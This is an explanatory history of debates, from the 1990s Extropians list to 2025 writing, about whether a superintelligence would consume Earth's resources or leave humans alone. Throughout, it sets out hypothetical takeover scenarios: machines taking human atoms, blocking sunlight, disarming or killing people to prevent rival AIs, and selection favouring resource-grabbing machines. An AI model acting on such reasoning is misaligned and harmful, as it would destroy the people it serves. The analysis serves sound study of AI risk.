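# Whether advanced AI would compete with humans for resources or ignore them: the early arguments and what became of them

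## The question and the people who first argued about it

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. One built as a machine would be made of matter and run on energy, both of which people also need. Whether it would compete with people for them is an old question in the theory of artificial intelligence. A machine that bears people no ill will may still need what they live on, such as the sunlight that feeds their crops, the minerals under their cities or, in the extreme case, the atoms of their bodies. People would then die as a side effect of a project that does not concern them. But space holds far more matter and energy than the Earth does, and a machine can do without air or a mild climate, so it may need nothing people have and leave them to carry on much as before, alongside something they do not understand.

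A small group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, debated this question in the late 1990s, mostly by email. The fear of machines was much older. Muehlhauser (2012) begins a timeline of ideas about AI risk in 1863, when Samuel Butler worried that machine intelligence might endanger humanity and recommended giving up machines.

### The Extropians list and Vinge's essay

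These transhumanists called themselves Extropians. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, traces the group to *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More and a friend started in 1988 with a first issue of 50 copies. The email list followed in 1991. Goertzel, who knew some of the members, described them as libertarian transhumanists who wanted every technology as fast as possible and as little government as possible. The web tool *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers about 130,000 messages that some 2,000 people wrote to the original list over roughly eight years.

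By September 1996 members of the list were already arguing about whether an AI would destroy humanity, though the argument then was about malice. One member contended that a single malicious AI could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, agreed that it could, but doubted that it would want to. He wrote that a superintelligence would have many projects, and that most of them would go better with the cooperation of human civilisation than without it, so its other aims would outweigh any desire to destroy. He asked for solid counterarguments. An obvious one is that a machine without malice, pursuing some harmless-sounding project, might have more use for people's land and atoms than for their cooperation.

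Much of the list's discussion of superintelligence went back to one essay, Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He called this event the Singularity, meaning a point past which existing models of the world no longer hold, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He counted human extinction among the possible results, but he based this mostly on an analogy with how people treat animals, not on any account of what the new minds would need.

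### The basic concepts

Vinge borrowed his starting point from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The Extropians called a superintelligence an "SI" or a "Power", the latter after the godlike beings in one of Vinge's novels. Vinge counted a human-equivalent mind that ran much faster as a superintelligence, but called it "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would take more than speed. He doubted, for example, that a dog's mind, run very fast, would produce one human insight in a thousand years of thinking.

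Seed AI worried and excited the list more than any other route to superintelligence. A seed AI is one that its makers build to improve its own design, and so expect to grow into a superintelligence. Its chief advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Goertzel called one of the more interesting young Extropians. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described this growth in terms of intelligence, efficiency and raw computing power. Power and efficiency together determine how intelligent the program is. A more intelligent program can rewrite its own code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again.

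Whether this loop runs away depends on how much each gain yields. If one unit of added intelligence lets the program find improvements worth another half unit, that half brings a quarter, and so on, the gains add up to two units and the program stalls. If every unit brings at least one more, the growth sustains itself. Yudkowsky called this threshold the Transcend Point and expected a long bottleneck before it, then a sharp jump that would pass the human level without stopping. When More doubted that superintelligence would follow so directly from human-level AI, Yudkowsky granted that More could be right, since all humans operate at roughly the same level, which might mark a universal bottleneck. But he expected such a stall to last ten years at most.

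A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or less. Vinge expected something like this, but in his 1998 answers to critics he added that a slow rise, or soft takeoff, would be "ever so much safer", and that he hoped for one. Speed matters to the dispute over resources because in a soft takeoff people keep some bargaining power for years, and many machines of differing ability may limit one another's power. After a hard takeoff, one machine may have no rival, and what happens to people then depends on what it needs and what it cares about.

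A mind would need matter partly to make computronium, which is matter rearranged to do as much computation as physics allows. Rock, seawater and living tissue do very little useful computing as they stand. The Extropians expected molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, to let almost any material serve as feedstock for something better. Yudkowsky could therefore write about superintelligences grinding people up for spare atoms without suggesting that they were cruel.

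The answer also depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final one. A machine whose one final goal is to prove theorems doesn't want computers for their own sake, but it has an instrumental reason to acquire them, and then the metals and electricity that go into them. If none of its final goals concerns human welfare, for or against, the machine is indifferent to people. Indifference is usually harmless in a person, but an indifferent machine that could take the planet apart might or might not harm people.

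### The colloquium of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian were invited but did not take part. Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list. Hanson left readers to judge how well the exercise had worked.

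Vinge observed that the most common criticism concerned his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable to people. Although resources were not the main subject, the claim bears on them, because if nobody can know anything about such a mind, nobody can say whether it will want the Earth. Hanson held that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in general terms. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this, and that he had come to find such a level-headed view more plausible over the previous five or ten years, though his intuition was still against it.

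The people whose views matter most for the question of resources took up these positions:

- Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, suggested that superintelligences might occupy a niche in which they do not compete with people at all, much as people and bacteria share the Earth without either ruling the other.
- Vinge found coexistence of this sort plausible and added that superhumans might prefer different real estate, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data can move faster. Unfortunately, he wrote, second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in human territory.
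- More questioned whether the world would change within days or weeks of the first superintelligence. He expected the new minds to work inside the existing economy, at the pace of everyone else.
- Hanson likewise looked to economics for his expectations and saw no reason for a sudden break in growth.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom Hanson invited but who sent no comment, had told an interviewer in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", as Goertzel records. Vinge credited him with a gentler scenario in which old-style humans keep the Earth and hard competition rules everywhere else.
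- Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, defined a "singleton" as a power that faces no external competition, and his thesis was that a permanent one would form before long. In a December post that Yudkowsky quoted, he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral".

Vinge sympathized most with Yudkowsky among the commentators he replied to. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge wanted to agree, but noticed that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not those claims were true.

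### Yudkowsky's three questions

The colloquium held comments to 1,500 words, which was not enough for Yudkowsky. He wrote *Singularity Analysis* as a longer answer and announced it to the list on 7 September 1998, in a post headed *SITE: Singularity Analysis*. Most of it deals with how minds grow and whether people can understand the result. One part lists reasons why superintelligences might never interact with people. A short passage on motives then reduces the fate of humanity to what he called the only three real questions:

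1. Do superintelligences still care about efficiency, or do they have all the computing power they could use? Do they need atoms for anything?
2. Do they consider humans valuable?
3. If they do, would they upgrade people by force?

Yudkowsky thought such a short list might suffice. He was inclined to bet that a superintelligence's treatment of people would follow a few simple rules, even though its mind would be beyond human understanding.

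The first case is a machine that needs atoms and does not value people. Yudkowsky concludes that "we're dead" even if the machine is not hostile, because it has a use for human bodies and everything around them, and nothing in its goals weighs against using them.

If the machine needs atoms and does value people, they survive, but it chooses whether they become superintelligences or stay human forever, "whichever is more efficient". He added in brackets that perhaps only the valuable part of people would remain. A machine that valued human thought but not human bodies, for instance, might keep the thought and run it on hardware that uses fewer resources, discarding much of what people would have wanted to keep.

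The third question matters most when resources are no constraint. If a machine that values people is willing to use force, it turns them into superintelligences whether they like it or not. Otherwise, it lets them live on "in Permutation City until we grow up". *Permutation City* is a Greg Egan novel in which people live as software in simulated worlds.

In the remaining case, the machine neither needs atoms nor values people. Yudkowsky thought it would probably give people all the computing capacity they wanted, on the theory that this encourages Singularities. He did not explain the theory, but presumably a species that expects generous treatment is more willing to build its successors. Otherwise, he wrote, people "just get left alone with our atoms".

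These rules overlap. If a machine values people, needs atoms and is unwilling to use force, one rule lets efficiency decide what people become and another lets people decide. Yudkowsky did not say which rule prevails. The first two questions matter most, and the main positions in the later debate differ in how they answer them.

| Does it need what people use? | Does it value people? | Outcome, according to Yudkowsky in 1998 | Position that depends on these answers |
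|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | People die | Machines displace people or use them as raw material |
| Yes | Yes | People survive in whatever form costs least | Everything depends on what exactly the machine values |
| No | No | People keep their atoms, perhaps with a gift of computing capacity | A superintelligence leaves people alone or ignores them |
| No | Yes | The machine upgrades people or lets them grow up at their own pace | A superintelligence looks after people |

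The table has no row for those who expect trade and law to protect people. They accept that a machine would need resources, and their argument does not depend on its caring about people. They expect people to have instrumental value to it, as trading partners or as parties to the same system of property. Yudkowsky's second question does not distinguish this kind of value from people mattering to the machine for their own sake.

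His first question also conflates two needs, since a machine might need atoms without needing the particular atoms that people live on. Vinge's neutron star is one example. In December 1998, Bostrom made the related argument that even if people who refused to move their minds into computers were a waste of resources, the universe had enough to support them. On that view, the issue is how much a machine would give up by sparing people, and whether it has any reason to do so.

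In 1998 Yudkowsky meant the second question in an unusual sense. He believed that morality is a matter of truth, and that a superintelligence would discard any arbitrary goals from its makers and pursue whatever goal was objectively right. Whether it would consider humans valuable therefore depended on whether they really are. He conceded that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity down for its atoms.

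Yudkowsky set out the three questions but declined to answer them. He saw "excellent arguments" on both sides of each, and said these changed from month to month, but he did not list them. After long consideration, he wrote, "I don't have the vaguest idea." He didn't think he needed an answer, because he already had a rule for how to act while the right goal was unknown. He later gave up that confidence, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to design benevolence into a machine. In January 2026 he debated More again. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he maintained that everyone dies if anyone builds a black-box superintelligence, one whose workings its makers cannot read. More replied that too much caution also does existential harm.

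## The view that a superintelligence would leave or pay us no attention

People who hold this view may accept that a superintelligence would care nothing for humanity, but still expect humanity to survive because they think people have nothing worth the effort of taking. They suggest that the machine might use other resources, leave the known universe, think so fast that digging up a planet would be too slow to be worthwhile, or gain too little from the Earth once it had the Sun.

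### A separate niche

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky credited the idea of a "noncompetitive ecology" to "Bostrum", apparently meaning Nick Bostrom, but Michael Nielsen made that argument in the 1998 colloquium. Yudkowsky probably confused the two men, since he headed the relevant part of his essay as a response to Vinge and Nielsen. In his own comment in the colloquium, Bostrom instead predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that matter within it would gradually take whatever form best served the ruling values.

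Nielsen objected to the assumption that superintelligent machines would take over. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area where people consider their own dominance important, and he thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would become one. It might not want to, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, or it might not be able to. Perhaps most important, he wrote, a machine in a niche of its own would have little incentive to dominate people. He called this outcome "Limited AI". People would remain in charge of parts of human life, which would continue much as before, and they might even use the machine, as they did the *Penicillium* fungus.

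Vinge extended Nielsen's comparison with people and bacteria. He wrote that people might not recognise a superintelligence as an intelligence, and might take it for another force of nature.

The comparison with bacteria is weaker than it looks. People kill bacteria with soap, chlorine and antibiotics wherever bacteria get in the way, and bacteria survive because they are everywhere and multiply fast. Humans are large, few and slow to breed, so orangutans may be a better comparison. People hardly compete with orangutans for food, yet they clear the orangutans' forest to plant oil palms. Two species avoid competing only if they don't both need anything scarce, and land is easy to forget when discussing food or energy. Nielsen offered Limited AI as one scenario among several, and it supports his modest claim that intelligence alone does not imply dominance. Whether people would be safe depends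 on whether everything the machine finds scarce is elsewhere.

### Leakage

Yudkowsky collected sixteen reasons why superintelligences might have little or nothing to do with people, and gave each a rough probability. Several are science fiction plots. He called the reasons "Zone Barriers", after a Vinge novel in which the highest minds can exist only at the edge of the galaxy.

The first entry, leakage, received a "moderate probability", the highest rating on the list. It assumes that our universe is inhospitable to superintelligences and easy to escape. Any superintelligence would then leak out at once, perhaps leaving a few artifacts behind, and humanity's world would be untouched. Yudkowsky treated this as a case of the noncompetitive ecology, since a mind that leaves the universe has moved to another niche. The only other entry rated as high was a machine that becomes certain that no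 goal has any value and so stops doing anything.

Yudkowsky thought much less of the idea that superintelligences would stay and keep out of human affairs on principle. He rated it "not plausible" and called it a failure of imagination that applied to superintelligence the old stereotype of the wise person who retires to a mountain and helps only those who ask. He also considered what would happen if the machines stayed on Earth and did not compete with humans, perhaps because their minds extended into some unlimited medium unknown to physics. They would remake the world to suit any goals they had that concerned humanity. Without such goals, they would ignore people, and the result for people would be much the same as leakage.

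He saw only one way for superintelligences to help people a little and otherwise leave them alone, which he called the Mortal/Singularity Compact. Under it, every superintelligence gives a quintillionth of its capacity to the species that created it, because one species in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences behaved before it creates its own. This seems to be the theory behind the gift of computing capacity in Yudkowsky's answers to his three questions. He thought the compact was unlikely.

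Leakage depends on unknown physics. Vinge wrote that such an escape no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him, partly because of Greg Egan's fiction, but neither he nor Yudkowsky proposed a mechanism. If escape took a lot of energy, the machine would first have to gather it, starting with whatever was nearby. Yudkowsky avoided this problem by assuming that escape is easy.

Machines might remain on Earth even if a superintelligence could easily leave. A program can copy itself, so a superintelligence could depart and also stay, or it could leave equipment behind to work the planet for its benefit. It would leave the planet untouched for people only if nothing there were of further use to it.

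Another possibility on the list is that superintelligences would stay in the universe but move to particular regions of it. Yudkowsky took the idea from David Brin's novels, in which maturing minds move ever closer to strong tidal forces, such as those around neutron stars and black holes. He found it at least slightly plausible that superintelligences would prefer some regions of space to others, and thought that people would very rarely have something they wanted. Six months later, another member of the Extropians mailing list argued that people had little to fear because superintelligences would migrate in this way.

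### Too fast to bother with atoms

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that predicting how superintelligences would treat people was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Billy Brown (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, was more optimistic. He argued that if it is hard for a mind to improve its own intelligence, no single machine will get far ahead, and many kinds of enhanced mind will develop together. If it is easy, a seed AI will pass from nanotechnology to something more exotic before people notice. Brown did not claim to know what it would do then, but he could not imagine it worrying about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms".

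Bostrom replied the next day, "Why not?" He argued that if the machine were better off with people's atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could die unless somebody had made sure that the machine was ethical.

This is compatible with Bostrom's remark three months earlier that the universe had enough resources to support people who refused to become software. He was describing what a superintelligence could leave people, while the reply to Brown was about what one without ethics would bother to take. The objection requires only that the atoms be worth more to the machine than the effort of collecting them, and with mature nanotechnology and no rivals that effort might be close to nothing.

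Brown answered on 29 March with the fullest statement of his case. He expected a superintelligence to work out its own ethics, and thought these more likely to be correct than human ones, but he based his argument on speed instead. Atoms, he wrote, are mostly useful for "bulky, clumsy, primitive applications like nanotechnology and electronic computers". A superintelligence would probably turn a few cubic metres of matter into a better computer, perhaps in hours or less, and move itself into it. It might then think 10^12 times faster than a human, so moving any larger amount of matter would seem agonizingly slow.

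At that speed, one second allows as much thought as a person could do in about 32,000 years, and one day allows 2.7 billion years' worth. Brown asked how willing anyone thinking that fast would be to wait several days for a project to finish.

What the machine did instead would depend on physics. If it could move into a custom-made reality, it would do so before changing any significant part of the Earth. Brown saw a very small chance that the move would accidentally destroy the planet, but thought a project needing high energies would probably have to take place elsewhere. If no such reality was possible, the machine would go to whatever part of the universe suited it best. It was unlikely to stay on Earth, because every suggested candidate involved exotic conditions, like those on the surface of a neutron star.

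A day later, in *Migrating SI*, Clemmensen (1999) pointed out an obvious difficulty with the time argument, which is that a mind in such a hurry would not want to spend time travelling. Light takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun, which at Brown's ratio comes to over four trillion years of human thought. Clemmensen suggested that a machine that wanted a neutron star would make one out of the Sun. If it had to migrate, it would take all the mass and energy it could, and balance what it used for propulsion against what it kept for computing on the way. Nearly all the mass in the solar system is in the Sun. Clemmensen wrote that using it would be engineering on an enormous scale but would require no new physics, unlike custom universes and faster-than-light travel.

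Brown replied that neither the Sun nor the whole solar system has enough mass to form a neutron star. He was right that stars like the Sun do not collapse in this way; they end as white dwarfs. He concluded that if a superintelligence's ideal home needs extreme energies, the solar system is probably too small to supply them.

He then listed what would have to be true for a departing machine to strip the solar system:

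- It has no morals.
- It cannot build what it wants without extreme conditions.
- It has no way to travel faster than ordinary spaceflight, which is slower than light.
- A large mass makes the journey better.
- It means to experience the journey, when it could switch itself to a waiting state.

Brown found all of these questionable, some highly so. Present theories of physics are incomplete, and he thought it unrealistic to expect a superintelligence to find no new effects to exploit.

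The waiting state undermines much of his own argument. A machine that can sleep through a voyage can also sleep while robots take the Earth apart, and it then loses nothing by waiting, whether for a few days or a few centuries. It could also stay awake and think about other things while slow machinery did the work. Bulk matter can still be valuable to a fast mind, even though the mind has good reason not to give it full attention.

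Unknown physics does not favour Brown's side either. New discoveries might make atoms irrelevant, or they might reveal new uses for them. Bostrom had asked whether the machine would be even slightly better off with people's atoms. Brown's reason for answering no applies only to a machine that leaves promptly, takes little with it and leaves nothing behind that is still working.

### Diminishing returns

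In July 1999 Robert Bradbury put numbers on a different argument. A list member had asked why a superintelligence would waste people, who are unique structures of information, just to get more raw material for computronium. Eugene Leitl, who also had evolutionary reasons to expect machines to displace people, replied that the atoms of a human body, if properly rearranged, could produce far more diversity and do so much faster. He called this "the rational agenda" for any rational entity.

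Bradbury (1999), in *IA vs. AI*, agreed about the atoms but doubted the motive, because every strategy yields less and less as an agent pushes it to its limit. His example was a solar system turned into a Matrioshka Brain, a set of nested shells of computers around a star in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. He estimated the gain from each part of the project:

| Part of the project | Computing capacity grows by a factor of |
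|---|---|
| Take apart one planet and use the material to capture the Sun's full output | about 10^13 |
| Replace existing computers with nanotechnology, which does 10^5 times as many operations per second in a thousandth of the volume | about 10^8 |
| Take apart most of the other planets | about 3 to 4 |

The first figure is the ratio of the Sun's output to the power that human civilisation produces. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts, and people were using somewhat more than 10^13 watts in 1999, so the ratio is a little over 10^13. The product of the first two gains is 10^21. The rest of the planets add little, because the outer shells have only waste heat to run on. More material would also provide more long-term memory, but Bradbury was not sure that a superintelligence would need it. He thought somebody would first have to explain why it would be rational to remember so many details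 that do not matter for survival.

Bradbury argued that after a gain of 10^21, "re-engineering humans" would hardly merit consideration. Such a mind would be mainly concerned with what to think about and which computing architecture to use for it. He thought the Earth was more likely to be destroyed because it blocked laser beams between two parts of the computer than because anyone wanted it for computronium. Even then, he expected the planet to survive. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, and a detour around the planet would add at most a few hundredths of a second. He thought the machine's nostalgic attachment to the Earth would outweigh so small a delay.

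Bradbury has a stronger argument than Leitl on the narrow point about bodies. All living people together have less than one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so a machine that has the rest of the solar system would gain almost nothing by adding them.

Tripling a capacity adds twice as much as all the earlier steps produced together, even though a factor of 3 looks negligible beside 10^21. The Earth contains roughly 1/450 of the mass of the planets, so if each planet contributes in proportion to its mass, the Earth would add about half a percent to the capacity already in place. That is about 5 × 10^18 times the capacity humanity started with. Whether a superintelligence would care about half a percent depends on its goals. It would not if it wants to solve a particular problem and already has computing power to spare, but it would if it wants as much computation as possible. Bradbury showed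 that adding matter brings diminishing returns in computation, but the Earth's safety depends on whether adding computation brings diminishing returns in whatever the machine wants.

The plan also threatens life on Earth more directly, because a machine that captures the Sun's full output takes the light that life depends on, unless it deliberately lets some through. An indifferent machine would not do so out of nostalgia. Bradbury admitted that he could not promise the Earth would survive, and that the outcome depended largely on how much of the Matrioshka Brain was uploaded human minds and how much was self-evolved AI.

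When Bradbury returned to the subject in May 2002, he argued that the Earth came "pretty far down on the computronium conversion schedule". Titan and Triton, the largest moons of Saturn and Neptune, would probably be near the top, followed by Uranus and everything further out. These places are very cold, which helps because the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information falls in proportion to its temperature. Bradbury concluded that people would have "at least a thousand years or so" to adapt gradually, and that a hard takeoff was questionable, at least in the physical world.

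In *Post Singularity Earth*, Lee Corbin (2002) accepted that nobody would take the Earth apart any time soon, since its iron core would be of no use to a superintelligence. But he asked why a superintelligence could not transform the surface within days or weeks of its arrival. In some likely scenarios, he wrote, people would not have a thousand minutes. Leitl added that the surface and the few metres of soil beneath it held enough fuel to complete the transformation in days. He thought the machine might even keep people alive throughout by knocking them out and wrapping them in cocoons for life support or uploading.

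Bradbury gave three replies. First, people might oppose the machine. Second, it would need to invent a way of turning raw materials into computronium that suited it. This would take longer than a few days, because a single cubic nanometre can hold 10^148 different patterns of atoms, and even the most advanced AI could not explore a meaningful fraction of them. Third, people can already reach space, so a superintelligence could presumably do so very early. It would make more sense for it to go there, where humans cannot easily follow, and improve itself from a safe distance.

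There are too many possible arrangements of atoms for any machine to find the best computronium by trying them all. But we can't infer from this how long a machine would need to find something more useful to it than topsoil. Human engineers can't search all arrangements of atoms either, yet they build computers. Human opposition is a better reason for a machine to leave, at least while it is weak enough for people to hurt, but it might give a stronger machine a reason to disarm people first.

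Corbin's distinction between the planet and its surface is the most useful point in the exchange. Nearly everything Bradbury said about conversion concerned the Earth as a whole, which is mostly rock and iron far below ground. People live on the surface, where the soil, water, power stations and computers would be the easiest things for a machine that started on Earth to reach. A low place in the order of conversion would give people time to prepare, a thousand years if Bradbury was right, but the Earth might still be converted eventually.

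### The separation equilibrium

The argument reappeared in economic form in early 2025 in *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer mkualquiera (2025). The post proposes complete separation as a third possibility beside human extinction and utopia. It treats an economy as a set of regions with resources and information flowing between them. A superintelligence would draw in capital, talent and computing power, work at speeds no human could match, and trade in things that people do not value or understand. The post gives these things nonsense names such as "hyperwaffles" because nobody can name them in advance. As the superintelligence had less reason to deal with human markets, two economies would form with little contact between them.

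The machine would move to places that suited its computers, such as orbital platforms, the deep ocean or converted asteroids. People would still need food, care and company, and would keep trading with one another for them. After a few generations it might seem to them that superintelligence had never happened. On this view, the greatest danger comes from trying to keep the machine inside the human economy, because it would then have to compete for the things people need.

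Readers' first objection concerned the transition to separation. One doubted that people would survive while a growing superintelligence was still learning what it needed. The reader suggested that it might block out the Sun for a year or ten to gain computing power, and only then learn how to get what it wanted without destroying a biosphere. The author, mkualquiera, conceded the point, replying that separation describes a possible end state and that nothing guarantees a safe transition to it. mkualquiera also agreed that people should therefore avoid building a superintelligence, since they would run enormous risks in return for a machine that left.

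Another reader pointed out that resources on Earth are easier to reach from here than those in space. The same reader added that people still need raw materials to satisfy their higher values, and have farmed and strip-mined on a vast scale to do so. The author answered that the Earth holds only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass-energy, so people need only make it marginally harder to take apart than the rest "to buy time". The percentage is right, but most of the solar system's mass is in the Sun, which a machine cannot mine in its first year.

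The author named three conditions under which the separation would fail: if the machine ran short of resources before it had developed alternatives, if something it could not replace existed only where people live, or if its goals specifically required things that people value. The first would be hard to avoid, because any superintelligence that people build will begin in their data centres and on their power grids, and will have to make or buy its first rockets and factories on Earth.

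A related policy proposal accepts that humans and AIs may compete for scarce resources and tries to reduce that competition. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) reports that the economics writer Noah Smith wants to speed up the development of outer space for this reason. Space is hostile to people but much less so to robots and computers. Smith also notes that as societies have grown richer, their consumption of goods has levelled off and more of their spending has gone to services, which suggests that a more advanced mind would not necessarily need more materials. Cheaper access to space would at least shorten the time during which machines can get what they need only from Earth.

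The abundance of resources in space would not give a superintelligence a reason to stop using the Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so it need not choose between them. Unlike a person with one pair of hands, a superintelligence that can build more machines can dig in many places at once, and its mines on Earth may help it reach the asteroids sooner. The abundance of space would protect people only if the machine lost more by taking the Earth than it gained, or if it had all it wanted before taking the Earth.

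Yudkowsky, who gave leakage a moderate probability in 1998, now agrees with Soares. He stated his conclusion in the title of a later essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that a rush to build smarter-than-human AI would most likely result in the AI consuming the Earth for resources to pursue some goal, wiping out humanity in the process.

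Soares also argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to concern itself with people even if it had no use for their atoms. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, and the second might compete with the first for everything it wants. To prevent this, the first would have to watch humanity closely while some people tried to evade it, and Soares thinks it would find killing them much easier. mkualquiera proposed instead that people and the first superintelligence agree on the separation, with commitments from both sides. But a machine that makes and enforces such an agreement is no longer ignoring people, and indifference to them would give it no reason to keep its commitments.

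## The view that machines would displace us through competition

Writers who argued that AI would leave people alone considered what one superintelligence would find worth taking. Others started from competition between machines and described two different mechanisms. In selection, many machines coexist, and the kinds that gather resources and copy themselves come to predominate, whatever their designers intended. In pre-emption, a single rational machine foresees that rivals could leave it worse off and removes them. The two are easy to confuse because people may lose everything either way, but selection requires a lasting population of rivals, which successful pre-emption would eliminate.

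### Moravec's robot economy

Hans Moravec thought selection would work through prices and profits. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he expected robots to surpass people in mind and body within about fifty years. Robots would run farming and manufacturing, and nearly all humans would work to amuse other humans. But he noted that service workers can buy food today because farmers and factory workers spend some of their wages on services. Robots would not buy services, so money would pile up in the robot industries while their goods sat in warehouses.

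Moravec proposed a political remedy. Voters would tax the robot companies and pay themselves a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. The companies would cooperate because they depended on human customers and had the law written into their software, and law-abiding companies would act together to suppress any that broke the law. He thought the vote would be one of the very few advantages that people kept. Anyone who wanted to grow into a superintelligent machine would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave the Earth.

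These controls would not reach far into space. Former humans, and company branches whose parent firms had failed, would pay no taxes there and would redesign themselves as they liked. Moravec called them "Exes" and expected them to settle most conflicts by bargaining, since a reputation for decency is valuable when everyone lives forever and remembers everything. Even so, an Ex that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and its matter and energy would serve another's goals. Exes would plan their own evolution, but no planner can foresee what beings more complex than itself will do, so selection would still determine which of them lasted.

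In Moravec's scenario, the Exes would eventually turn everything they reached into computing machinery, and the robots guarding the Earth could not stop them. He estimated that the matter of one human body, used as efficiently as physics allows, could store the encoded biospheres of a thousand galaxies. People might live on as simulations inside the minds that had absorbed them. The gentler scenario that Vinge credited to him, in which humans keep the Earth, would therefore be temporary.

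Moravec accepted this outcome. The abstract of *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) calls the machines a "worthy successor" to humanity or, seen another way, humanity transformed. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Minsky liked Moravec's idea of the machines as our "mind-children" and saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". Their attitude affects how bad the outcome would be, but not how likely it is.

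### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist, saw the same prediction as a reason to stop developing the technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) quoted a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot*. When the isthmus of Panama rose to join the Americas, mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He added that governments do not leave markets completely free, and could support people on the proceeds of robot labour, perhaps for a long time.

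Joy called this "a textbook dystopia". He was just as troubled by a passage from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski had argued that people would hand decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until society was so complex that switching them off would be suicide. In his account, this would happen without machines seizing power or people deliberately giving it up.

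Joy's own warning was mostly about self-replication, which he saw as the common danger of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a replicator can make many copies of itself. He quoted the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who had suggested that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than existing solar cells might outcompete real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Such replicators would need no intelligence, and Drexler pointed out that they could be superior "in an evolutionary sense" without being valuable.

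A pension could protect people from high prices, at least for a while, but not from a runaway replicator. Joy proposed relinquishment, in which humanity would give up research into the most dangerous technologies. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. That precedent is weaker for Moravec's robots than for Drexler's plants, because a state can give up a weapon that it would rather nobody had, whereas robots would displace workers because they are profitable. Joy noted that widespread commercial use would make relinquishment much harder to verify.

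### Leitl's population of machines

In a May 2002 exchange about whether machines would convert the Earth's surface, Eugen Leitl applied the idea of selection to superintelligences. Lee Corbin had supposed that a new AI would ignore matter a few kilometres away during its first minutes, because the distance would seem enormous to such a fast mind. Leitl asked why people always assumed there would be only one individual. In a population, the next being may be a centimetre away, and growth can spread outwards without any individual having to wait for distant matter. He also asked why people proposed "outlandish motivations" for these beings when reproduction was enough.

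If he was right, two of the arguments for being left alone are much weaker. Billy Brown had doubted that a very fast mind would wait for bulk matter, but a population can spread even if none of its members is patient. Robert Bradbury had argued that the benefits of more matter diminish. But if a million machines have all the computing power they want and stop growing, while one keeps doubling its numbers, its descendants outnumber the million after twenty doublings. Unless the machines that stopped growing restrain the others, the outcome depends more on what the fastest-growing machines do than on what most machines want at the start.

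A day earlier Leitl had written that humans "do not register" in an ecology built on such principles, and that most would die within hours or days unless something protected them. He agreed with Bradbury that the machines would go into space, but only because a planet's surface limits growth, and he expected them to use the Earth as well.

Corbin hoped for AIs with a built-in incentive to be reasonably nice to people. Leitl thought "reasonably" was not good enough. He argued that the constraints would have to be watertight and also prevent less considerate variants from evolving and spreading. He dismissed singletons, Bostrom's term for powers without external competition, as "unphysical". He claimed that most designs for one would do nothing, others would grow uncontrollably, and the few that remained stable would stagnate, but he gave no evidence for these proportions. His best hope was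 a soft takeoff, which would let more people keep up with the machines.

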